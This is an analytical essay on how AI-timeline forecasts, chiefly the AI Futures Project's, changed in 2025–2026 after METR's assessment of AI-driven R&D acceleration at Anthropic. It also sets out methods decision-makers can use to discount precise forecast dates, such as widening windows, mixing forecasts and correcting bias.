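The agreement is still some evidence that none of the three sources has a serious fault. METR's tests, staff surveys and sales figures can go wrong in different ways, so such a fault in one would probably have moved its date away from the other two. Kokotajlo became only slightly more confident, which seems about right for a correlation near 0.8.

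He was also reassured by a fourth method, which puts the equivalent milestone in mid-2027 at 75% of the pace of *AI 2027*. But he helped write that story, and its date came partly from his own expectations, so this method isn't independent of him either.

The forecaster matters more here than the method. Lifland used the same three methods as Kokotajlo, but his median is more than two years later.

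## Did AI forecasts in 2025 and 2026 sharpen because of evidence?

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates four times since it published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It moved them later in December 2025, then earlier in April, August and November 2026. In August its forecasters felt "somewhat more confident", and by November they agreed on a year. Some of these changes came from new evidence, and others from new models and revised guesses.

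### What the dates refer to

The Automated Coder can replace a leading AI company's programmers. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can replace its scientists too. At that point the company would rather have AI researchers alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Replacing the scientists requires research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.

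Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) can match or beat the best human experts at nearly every kind of intellectual work, including work unrelated to AI research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* defines superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

The project expects these milestones to come fairly close together, but it is unsure how close. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of the Automated Coder, and a 60% chance within three years.

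The November dates are also conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. Someone who expects governments or companies to slow AI development could accept that a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027 under this condition and still doubt that one will exist by then.

### Later dates in December, earlier ones by August

The December model moved full coding automation three to five years later, largely because it assumed a smaller research speedup from AI that could not yet do all the coding. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved this to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. His 10th percentile was mid-2027 and his 90th was 2085. Kokotajlo intuitively expected earlier dates than the model gave, but he mostly deferred to it.

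This change came more from the new model than from new observations. It may have been in the wrong direction, since METR's later findings suggest that AI was about to speed up research a great deal. Those findings wouldn't vindicate the *AI 2027* models, because the models' early dates came partly from a coding error.

These are the two forecasters' medians for the Automated Coder:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
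|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change had the best support from measurements. METR had revised its set of tasks and tested new models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and time horizons were doubling faster than the forecasters had assumed. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier.

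One change that AI Futures Project reported came from judgement. Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If time horizons double every 4 months, a threshold one third as high arrives about six months sooner, which is roughly a third of the 18 months by which his median moved.

By August both medians had moved about another half a year earlier. Lifland and colleagues felt more confident because their models and evidence had improved, and because three methods gave similar dates. Since December, Lifland's 10th percentile had hardly changed, but his median had moved two and a half years earlier and his 90th percentile had moved from 2085 to 2070. The range between his 10th and 90th percentiles had narrowed from about 57 years to 43, entirely at the late end, and it will be a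 very long time before anyone can check whether that change was right.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The November forecast depends heavily on one source, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work.

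Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks with checkable answers about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was very uncertain and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that this number had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR made other assumptions about the spread of difficulty among benchmark tasks, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

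The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that other developers may tune their models more to the benchmarks. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

Unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely. Someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and then returned to its old rate. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that this argument no longer works once the internal models are on the graph. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

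METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration. It thought that causes other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

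Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. The redacted material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, so readers can examine the benchmark trend in some detail but have to trust METR about its cause.

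Anthropic's public account had been more cautious, saying in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

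### From a doubled pace to a date in 2027

If AI causes 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues used that figure in November. Kokotajlo had given a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All of the project's forecasters now thought one would likely arrive in 2027, and their estimates of the chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

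Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers must be working faster by much more than a factor of 1.7 or 2. Cotra works at METR, but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument starts from two sources of AI progress, larger training runs and better methods. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, and training runs still do, better methods must now contribute three units to double the total from two to four. Cotra estimates that progress in methods must have sped up about 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 times because AI may not be responsible for all of the speed-up.

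Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In the simple model that Cotra uses, labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the rate at which methods improve is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

The last step adjusts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour than reaching it did. Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about 10 times as fast.

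Cotra calculates that if better AI keeps speeding up AI research, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and that its pace doubles again after each amount of progress that used to take a year. The next such amount takes six months, the one after takes three, and the one after that takes one and a half. However many of these amounts are needed to reach superintelligence, they all fit into the next twelve months.

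But if the pace rises from 2 to 3 to 4 instead of doubling, there is no such limit. Five years of progress at the old pace then take about 17 months, and twenty years take about 32 months. The two patterns are still hard to tell apart in METR's measurements, which cover only about a year of faster progress. The shape of the curve mattered just as much in titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* models.

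### Reasons to think the November change was earned

METR's evidence came from outside the AI Futures Project and concerned how much AI speeds up AI research, the central mechanism in the project's model. The December revision had depended mainly on a guess about this speedup, so a better estimate should have moved the forecast a long way.

The result also surprised people close to the subject. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. When researchers don't expect a result, they are less likely to have found it by looking for it.

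Greenblatt had said in his spring article for Redwood Research that a genuine fourfold speed-up of Anthropic's staff would change his mind. Cotra's tenfold estimate is well above that threshold. Because Greenblatt set it before seeing the evidence, he had less room to choose one that suited his conclusion.

Still, the forecast dates shifted more than the ranges narrowed. In August, Kokotajlo already gave a 40% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between January and November 2027. In November, he gave a similar or somewhat higher probability to the same year, but for a harder milestone. The word "likely" also leaves substantial probability for later dates. If a forecaster's probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 rose from 15% to 60%, they would be less certain whether it would arrive by then, because the variance p(1−p) would have risen from 0.13 to 0.24.

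The larger change was in how much the forecasters agreed. In August, Lifland's and Kokotajlo's 90th percentiles for the Automated Coder were 40 years apart. Three months later, they gave the same year for the next milestone. They were reacting to the same document and still shared a model, so their agreement is not much stronger evidence than one careful forecaster's opinion.

### A result the August forecasts had almost ruled out

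The finding that supports the November date also counts against the August forecasts. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, the August model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Less than three months later, the project accepted 1.7 as its estimate of the speedup.

A calibrated forecaster should be this surprised about one time in 25, so one miss doesn't prove much. But the missed quantity was central to the model, and the forecasters had just said they felt more confident. Either the inputs needed wider ranges or the model had the wrong form. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in November but reached no strong conclusion.

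This matters for the earliest of their new dates. They got it by running the August model many times and keeping only the runs in which AI speeds up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. This filtering updates the model's inputs but keeps its form.

Suppose that before November someone gave an 80% chance to the model having roughly the right form and 20% to an alternative under which a speed-up of 1.7 or more had a 30% chance. If the speed-up was real, the probability that the model was right should have fallen to about 35%, because the result was much more likely under the alternative. A date that relies on the model should therefore count for less after the surprise.

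The low August probability is also a reason to wonder whether 1.7 is right. A forecaster who gave that speed-up a 4% chance would need evidence 24 times as likely under it as under a smaller one to reach even odds. If the evidence were only ten times as likely, they should end up at about 30%. METR's staff may have seen evidence that strong, but the public evidence, which gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, seems weaker.

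The lowest total factor METR considered unsurprising was 1.3, for which the same calculation puts AI's contribution at only about 1.2. That is no higher than the speed-up Lifland and colleagues assumed for May 2026 in one version of their filtered model. METR's range is therefore consistent with very little having changed since the spring.

The project tried several other methods, which gave these dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher:

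| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| August model, filtered to match the 1.7 speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research taste, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Staff reports of AI uplift, growing exponentially | mid-2028 |

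The dates span about 16 months, a narrow range for such different methods. But they rely heavily on data from one company, so an error in its benchmark trend or staff reports could affect several of them at once. Some also leave out factors the project considers important. For example, extrapolating the share of automated tasks does not account for automation speeding up further progress. Staff reports may also be too optimistic. The project published quickly because it thought the matter was urgent, and warned that its modelling might contain errors.

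February 2027 will be an early test of the filtered model, because a Superhuman AI Researcher exists by then in half of the runs that passed the filter. If there is no sign of one by spring, the model will have done poorly, but the forecasters' own judgement that one will arrive during 2027 could still prove right.

### What critics dispute

Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings but then argued against the 2027 dates in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). His most important objection is about the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI. METR studied whether AI speeds up AI research, not whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else. People who forecast late dates often think it wouldn't, because they expect it to need data from other fields that takes a long time to collect. Someone who held that view in October has no reason to drop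 it because of METR's assessment.

This objection seems right, but it affects the two November forecasts differently. METR's results are fairly direct evidence about when AI will replace AI researchers. The 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 also depends on the later step being quick, and the project has much the same evidence about that as it had in August.

Tadepalli also suggests that much of the acceleration comes from experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but he notes that it did not rule out experiment compute. If researchers become more productive, a sensible company will give them more of it. Under Cotra's formula, if experiment compute were twice its trend, the labour speed-up she needs would fall from 4–9 times to 2–4.5 times.

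It is hard to say how much this should delay the date. If Anthropic bought more experiment compute because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was still indirectly responsible for that part of the acceleration. But compute costs money and requires chips, so that part can't compound as easily as software improvements can.

The critics have a stronger case about staff reports. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees voted with emoji and reported that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster in October. Cotra notes that this is close to her own estimate. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample, its framing and how it divided up the answers (METR, 2026).

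Tadepalli calculates that if AI made researchers even 7 times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its AI models. He doubts that its researchers would agree. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would give up an estimated 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its compute to keep their AI models. Tadepalli converts these figures into a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

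The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because OpenAI asked about using its best AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. So the 1.3 leaves out whatever speed-up GPT-5.2 already gave, and it also describes a different company. The true figure could easily be well above 1.3 and well below 12.

Tadepalli's other evidence is that Google DeepMind, which many people had stopped counting among the leading AI companies, has caught up on benchmarks with its latest Gemini models. Observers thought DeepMind had weaker AI to use internally, so catching up should have been difficult if internal AI were already the main driver of progress. He accepts that DeepMind may still be behind on models it hasn't released, so this is only modest evidence.

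In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. But he also thinks the forecasters should have changed their forecasts months earlier. Six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had published a description of Claude Opus 5.5 that included an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

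If he is right, some of the November jump was a late response to evidence that was already public. The forecasters had a decent reason to wait, since an outside evaluator's findings deserve more weight than a company's claims about itself. But their own model assigned a low probability to a result that Anthropic was already close to reporting, so they seem to have updated slowly.

### A panel whose median is 2050

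LEAP, the panel of experts and superforecasters, gave a very different answer in its spring survey. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how likely it was that more than half of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen before 2100. Assuming it did, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

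The condition makes the dates look earlier than the experts' full forecast. Multiplying by 80% gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall median is therefore closer to 2057 than to 2050. (This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not belong to the same person.)

LEAP's experts had changed their forecasts only a little over the previous nine months. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040. On its scale, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Over roughly the same period, the AI Futures Project moved its coding dates years later and then reversed most of that change.

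### Definition, evidence or method?

Differences in definition explain little of the gap between the two groups. LEAP's AGI has to beat top-10% professionals at 90% of non-physical work, while the AI Futures Project's TED-AI has to match the very best experts at nearly everything, which is harder. If the required ability were the only difference, the AI Futures Project should have given the later date, but it gave the earlier one.

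LEAP's question also has requirements that could delay its date: the system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. LEAP's experts also had to allow for wars, regulation and deliberate slowdowns, while the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. These differences could easily add some years, and a long slowdown could add many more. But it would take a delay of many years to turn a good chance before 2028 into a 20% chance by 2039.

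New evidence explains a smaller part of the gap. LEAP's survey closed six months before METR published its assessment, and LEAP's experts might answer differently now. But the gap already existed in the spring. In May, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that there was at least a 60% chance that AI would be doing AI research without humans by the end of 2028. He used public information, most of which LEAP's panellists could also have seen. METR's findings then moved Kokotajlo's date for a Superhuman AI Researcher by about a year, a small fraction of the gap of more than 20 years.

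Most of the remaining disagreement probably comes from how each group expects AI progress to unfold. The AI Futures Project models a loop in which automated research produces better AI, which soon spreads to every other kind of work. LEAP's panellists answered however they liked, and many of them may expect a long delay between excellent AI researchers and AI that can do nearly every office job. Both groups could therefore be right about coding and still disagree by decades about AGI. Benchmarks can't settle this, because the loop hasn't yet run far enough for anyone to see where it leads.

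LEAP's experts expected much slower progress on METR's tasks than has happened, which is a reason to give LEAP less weight than the AI Futures Project. But the AI Futures Project has now been surprised by the quantity central to its own forecasts, and its forecasters disagreed by decades about the late end of the range until one document brought their estimates together.

Suppose a reader treats TED-AI and LEAP's AGI as roughly the same milestone and gives the AI Futures Project four times as much weight as LEAP. If the project's chance of TED-AI before 2028 is taken as 50%, the reader's chance is about 40%, so their 10th percentile falls in 2027. Their 90th percentile is still about 2057, even if they assume that the project is certain of TED-AI by the 2050s. With equal weights, the 90th percentile is around 2100. Giving weight to both forecasts therefore produces a window at least 30 years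 wide, but still leaves a large chance that the milestone arrives next year.

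## How should decision-makers discount exact dates?

An exact date can influence people more than its evidence warrants. Anyone planning around one has to decide how far to trust its precision and whether trusting it less would change the plan.

### How people react to exact numbers

US intelligence agencies often tell analysts to express uncertainty in words, partly because they fear that numbers would make a guess look rigorous. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this fear on 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers, and 3,017 people recruited online.

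In the first experiment, participants read about proposed missions, such as a hostage rescue or a drone strike. Some, chosen at random, read the intelligence estimates in words, such as "likely", and the others read them as percentages, such as 65%. They then used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and for waiting to gather more information.

The numbers made people more cautious. Among online participants, they lowered support for acting by an average of 0.45 points. Among 199 officials who saw only the hostage rescue, average support for acting was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, and average support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The other 208 officials saw three scenarios, and their overall support for acting hardly differed between words and numbers.

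The second experiment was less favorable to numeric probabilities. Participants answered 35 questions about world affairs, giving probabilities in words or percentages. The officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. With other ways of translating words into numbers, the gap was 6% to 11%. Among the more accurate half of participants, Friedman and colleagues found no significant gap.

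A later survey casts some doubt on that result. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports on 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. They were about equally overconfident whether they gave their estimates in words or in numbers, so there is only weak evidence that using numbers makes forecasters more overconfident.

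Neither study compared fine numbers with coarse ones, which would be closer to comparing "May 2028" with "2028". Zhang and Schwarz made that comparison with lengths of time in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days* (2012). They told 90 students that a construction project would take "1 year", "12 months" or "52 weeks", and asked them to circle the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar. The time between the two dates averaged 140 days for "1 year", 105 for "12 months" and 84 for "52 weeks". Changing the unit from years to weeks narrowed the range by 40%, although it gave the students no more information about the project.

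The effect seems to depend on the source. In another experiment, people read that a new type of car would go on sale in "2 years" or "104 weeks", and guessed how late it would be if it missed that date. When the announcement came from the company's well-regarded research chief, they guessed 17.6 months for "2 years" and 9.6 for "104 weeks". The unit made no clear difference when the source was a rumour on a fan website. The samples were small, but if the pattern holds for AI, readers will infer the most from a named month when a respected forecaster gives it.

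People also trust exact figures more. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes a price-guessing game in which players preferred advisers who suggested amounts like $63 to those who suggested amounts like $60. This preference has some basis because Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's more precise estimates tended to be more accurate. But that relationship needn't hold when the precision comes from a formula, like the one that turned Kokotajlo's three rough inputs into May 2028.

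Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) report in *Cheap talk and credibility* that people rely on an adviser's confidence when feedback about accuracy is missing or costly. Forecasts of AGI can go many years without such feedback, so a confident forecaster may keep an audience for that long without evidence of accuracy.

Forecasters probably won't lose influence by admitting uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied*, ran 12 studies with 17,615 people, who predicted things like sports scores and COVID-19 deaths and then saw an adviser's best guess. In 11 of the 12, people were at least slightly more likely to follow the advice when it came with a range. The ranges were of ordinary size, though, and readers may be less persuaded by one that runs from 2027 to 2070.

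### Widening the window to match past errors

The simplest discount is to widen the forecaster's window based on their own record. Suppose someone's 80% windows have contained only half of the outcomes. In a bell curve, the middle 80% extends 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the centre, while the middle 50% extends only 0.67. The forecaster's next window should therefore be about 1.9 times as wide (1.28 divided by 0.67).

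| Share of outcomes that 80% windows caught | Multiply the width by |
|---|---|
| 70% | 1.2 |
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.9 |
| 40% | 2.4 |

A short record gives only a rough estimate of the right multiplier. If five of ten independent windows contained the outcome, the forecaster's long-run hit rate could plausibly be from 19% to 81%, and the right multiplier from about 1 to more than 5. With 25 of 50, the multiplier would plausibly be between 1.4 and 2.8.

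AI forecast windows are lopsided, so decision-makers should stretch them in multiples of the waiting time instead of adding equal numbers of months to both ends. Kokotajlo's August forecast put the 10th percentile for the Automated Coder about 5 months away, the median 15 months away and the 90th percentile 44 months away. Suppose, for illustration, that his past 80% windows had caught half of the outcomes. Correcting for that by moving the 10th percentile 1.9 times as far from the median in months would put it in April 2026, before he made the forecast.

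The original 10th percentile is a third of the median wait. Raising 3 to the power of 1.9 gives about 8, so the new 10th percentile is an eighth of the median wait, or about two months away, in October 2026. The same method moves the 90th percentile from April 2030 to spring 2036. Because the range widens in both directions, doubting an exact date doesn't have to mean expecting a later one.

Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested windows built from past errors. The US Energy Information Administration's yearly forecast of quantities such as oil prices and electricity sales gives a central path and some alternative scenarios, but no probabilities. Kaack and colleagues grouped the agency's past errors by lead time and used them to draw a bell curve around each later forecast. They compared these curves with the actual values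 of 18 quantities between 2002 and 2015.

The bell curve based on past errors had the best CRPS of four methods for nine quantities and the second best for five more. It also did better than treating the agency's scenarios as a forecast. The range between the highest and lowest scenarios contained the actual value only 14% of the time. The agency had never said how likely this was, but anyone who expected the actual value to fall within the range would usually have been wrong.

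These windows work only if future errors resemble past ones. Kaack and colleagues considered their sample of about 30 years of forecasts very small, and they warned that errors may change as markets, technology and the agency's models change. AI forecasters have far shorter records, and the pace of AI progress has already changed at least once over the period those records cover.

### Mixing in a broader forecast

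Widening suits a forecaster whose errors are generally larger than stated. Some forecasters are instead right most of the time and occasionally miss by a long way. For them it is better to keep the sharp forecast and mix it with a broad one:

mixed probability = w × sharp probability + (1 − w) × broad probability

Here w is the weight on the sharp forecast. If the sharp forecast gives a milestone an 80% chance by the end of 2028, the broad one gives 20%, and w is 0.5, the mixed probability is 50%. The broad forecast could come from a panel such as LEAP or from how long similar technologies have taken.

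Decision-makers can use the sharp forecaster's record to decide how much weight to give its forecasts. Suppose that, in six of ten settled forecasts, the sharp forecast gave the actual date four times as much probability density as the broad one did, and in the other four it gave a tenth as much. On its own, the sharp forecast has an average log score 0.09 points worse than the broad one. But a mixture with 53% weight on the sharp forecast, which is the best weight for this record, scores 0.31 points better than the broad one. The mixture scores better because it keeps much of the sharp forecast's gain when that forecast is right, while the broad forecast limits the loss when it is wrong. A sharp forecaster can therefore deserve about half the weight even if its record is slightly worse than a vague alternative's.

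If the sharp forecast had done well eight times out of ten, the best weight would have been 82%. A difference of two outcomes changes the weight by almost 30 percentage points, so a weight from such a short record is only a rough estimate.

### Correcting for bias

If events keep happening earlier than a forecaster predicts, decision-makers can move the forecaster's dates earlier. But an average error from a few forecasts is partly luck, so the correction should usually be smaller than that average.

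Suppose that in nine independent forecasts, events came six months earlier than forecast on average, with a standard deviation of 18 months. The average then has a standard error of 18/√9, or six months. If forecasters in the field typically have a lasting bias of about six months in one direction or the other, then

share of the average error to correct = 6² / (6² + 6²) = one half

Decision-makers should move the dates three months earlier rather than six. With 36 forecasts, the standard error would fall to three months and the correction would rise to about five months.

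Even this correction may be too large if the bias changes over time. Kaack and colleagues found that correcting the energy agency's central forecasts for past bias made them worse for most of the 18 quantities. Since 2022, AI forecasters have mostly expected progress later than it came, but earlier forecasters often expected it too soon, so a partial correction seems wise here too.

Decision-makers can easily discount twice for the same misses. If a forecaster's windows missed because every date was too late, moving the dates earlier fixes part of the problem. Decision-makers should then measure how far the corrected dates still miss, and widen the windows only enough to cover that. A forecaster may also have discounted the dates before publishing them. Lifland and Halstead both adjusted their August forecasts by judgement to allow for faults in their model, so a reader who adds the usual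 allowance for model error may be counting it twice.

### When there is no record

For quantities with few past forecasts, Kaack and colleagues suggest setting the window by how much the quantity has varied. This method was best for three of their 18 quantities and second best for eight. An AI milestone happens only once, so it has no such history, but the forecaster's earlier medians can serve a similar purpose. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder became about two years earlier over the eight months before August. If he thought new evidence might move it that far again, a window of only a few months would have contradicted that belief. His window of about three years was at least wide enough to avoid this contradiction.

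Decision-makers can also use other people's errors to estimate how overconfident a forecaster is. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had made every judgement with less certainty. That is a good reason to expect an unknown forecaster to be too sure. It doesn't justify cutting every 90% to 57%, because the officials answered a survey quickly, while an AI forecaster may have spent months on a model. Two minutes of training also reduced the officials' overconfidence significantly, so an experienced forecaster's estimates may need a smaller discount.

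When the right discount is a guess, one can try several sizes and see whether the decision changes. Often it won't.

### When a discount changes the choice

Suppose a milestone would cause a loss of 10 units, and preparing for it would avoid the whole loss. It is worth preparing if

chance of the milestone × loss avoided > cost of preparing

or, equivalently, if the chance is greater than the cost divided by the loss avoided. If preparing costs 1, the threshold is 10%. If it costs 6, the threshold is 60%. The table gives the average cost of each choice before and after a discount that cuts the chance from 80% to 50%.

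| | Milestone has an 80% chance | Milestone has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8 | 5 |
| Prepare at a cost of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prepare at a cost of 6 | 6 | 6 |

The cheap preparation is worth buying at either 80% or 50%, so the discount doesn't affect that decision. The expensive one is worth buying at 80% but not at 50%. If preparing would avoid only half of the loss, the probability needed to justify each preparation would double. For the expensive one, it would exceed 100%, so that preparation would never be worth buying.

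In the August forecasts, Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder a 90% chance of arriving by the end of April 2030, Halstead a little over 60%, and Lifland a little over 50%. Someone with a 10% threshold for preparing should prepare under all three forecasts. With a 60% threshold, the case for preparing is clear under Kokotajlo's forecast and marginal under Halstead's, while under Lifland's they should do nothing.

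Sometimes decision-makers must choose when to be ready rather than whether to prepare. If each month of being ready too early does 1 unit of harm and each month of being ready too late does 9, the best date to aim for is the forecast's 10th percentile, because 1/(1 + 9) is 10%. The three August forecasts have similar 10th percentiles, so someone facing these harms could largely ignore how much the later percentiles differ.

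People tend to adjust their estimates too little when an error in one direction is worse than an error in the other. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* describes experiments in which overestimating and underestimating had different consequences, and participants moved their estimates less than they should have, given how little they knew. A planner who is too sure of the median date may likewise aim for a date too close to it.

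### Time to prepare and time to wait

These thresholds assume that preparation takes no time. Suppose it takes 18 months, costs 6 and would avoid a loss of 10, and that the milestone has a 20% chance of arriving within 18 months and an 80% chance of arriving within four years. If the planner cares only about those four years, preparing helps only if the milestone arrives after the first 18 months, which has a 60% chance. That is exactly the threshold, although the 80% chance of arrival within four years is well above it.

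An exact early date can be a reason against starting a slow project. If decision-makers discount that date and shift probability from the next year to the two or three years after it, the project becomes more attractive.

Waiting for more evidence is worthwhile only if some possible result would change the choice. Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving, and six months of evidence will raise this to 80% or lower it to 20%, with equal probability. Preparing costs 6 units, and being unprepared if the milestone arrives costs 10. Without waiting, the best choice is to do nothing, at an average cost of 5. A planner who waits can prepare if the chance rises, at a cost of 6, and do nothing if it falls, at an average cost of 2. These average to 4, so the evidence is worth 1 unit.

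Waiting is also risky, because the milestone might arrive before a late start pays off. If there is a 10% chance of this when the evidence points to 80%, the overall average rises to 4.5, which is still better than 5. But if preparing costs only 1, the planner should prepare whether the evidence points to 80% or 20%, so there is no reason to wait for it.

To make this comparison, the planner has to know how far the probability is likely to move. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) call this responsiveness to new information in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, and distinguish it from the reliability of the evidence and the range of reasonable opinion. More study won't change a 50% estimate that a fair coin will land heads, but it might change a 50% estimate that comes from ignorance. In their experiment, national security officials took all three into account when judging proposed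 actions, so it seems worth telling decision-makers about each.

### Exact estimates with resilience

Lewis, in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, argues that forecasters should give their exact best guess and also state how easily it would change, which he calls its resilience. For example, a forecaster might give a 12% chance of a famine in South Sudan this year and expect that estimate to change by six percentage points after another five hours of work. Replacing 12% with "about 10%" or "unlikely" discards information and leaves the reader to guess how uncertain the forecaster is. Anyone who later uses 10% instead of 12% in a calculation also starts with an error of one sixth.

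Lewis argues that rounding can cause a small but real loss that researchers fail to detect, so the extra digits may be useful even if the forecaster isn't unusually skilled. Someone who can't reliably tell 42% from 43% may still be right slightly more often than wrong about which event is likelier.

Lewis argues that if a decision depends on the difference between 10% and 12%, the estimate needs more research, and that the unrounded number is still the better guide when there is no time for it. This is his answer to a second objection, that such a small gain can't matter in practice because a decision that sensitive is too fragile to take seriously. He accepts that precision is sometimes a waste of words, such as when someone going into town tells a friend when they will be back.

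Someone forecasting an AI date could write "May 2028, but I expect to move this by about nine months over the next year". Readers could start checking the expected change within a year, long before anyone knows whether the date was right. If the forecaster's dates keep moving by two years at a time, they overstated how stable their estimates were.

Naming the month adds almost nothing to a forecast whose window is several years wide, though Lewis is right that rounding loses information. A month on its own may also lead readers to imagine a narrower window, as the students in the calendar experiment did. Forecasters can avoid most of this by always giving the month with its window and keeping the exact figure for calculations that use it.

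### Plans that hold across dates

Some people who campaign for a pause in AI development argue that most changes in AI forecasts shouldn't affect anyone's plans. In their view, the risk has been high enough and close enough for years, and a good plan should work whether the milestone comes in 2027 or 2035, because one that has to change with every new forecast is too fragile. They also complain that people abandon good projects that would produce results in 2029, look for faster ones, and end up with worse ones.

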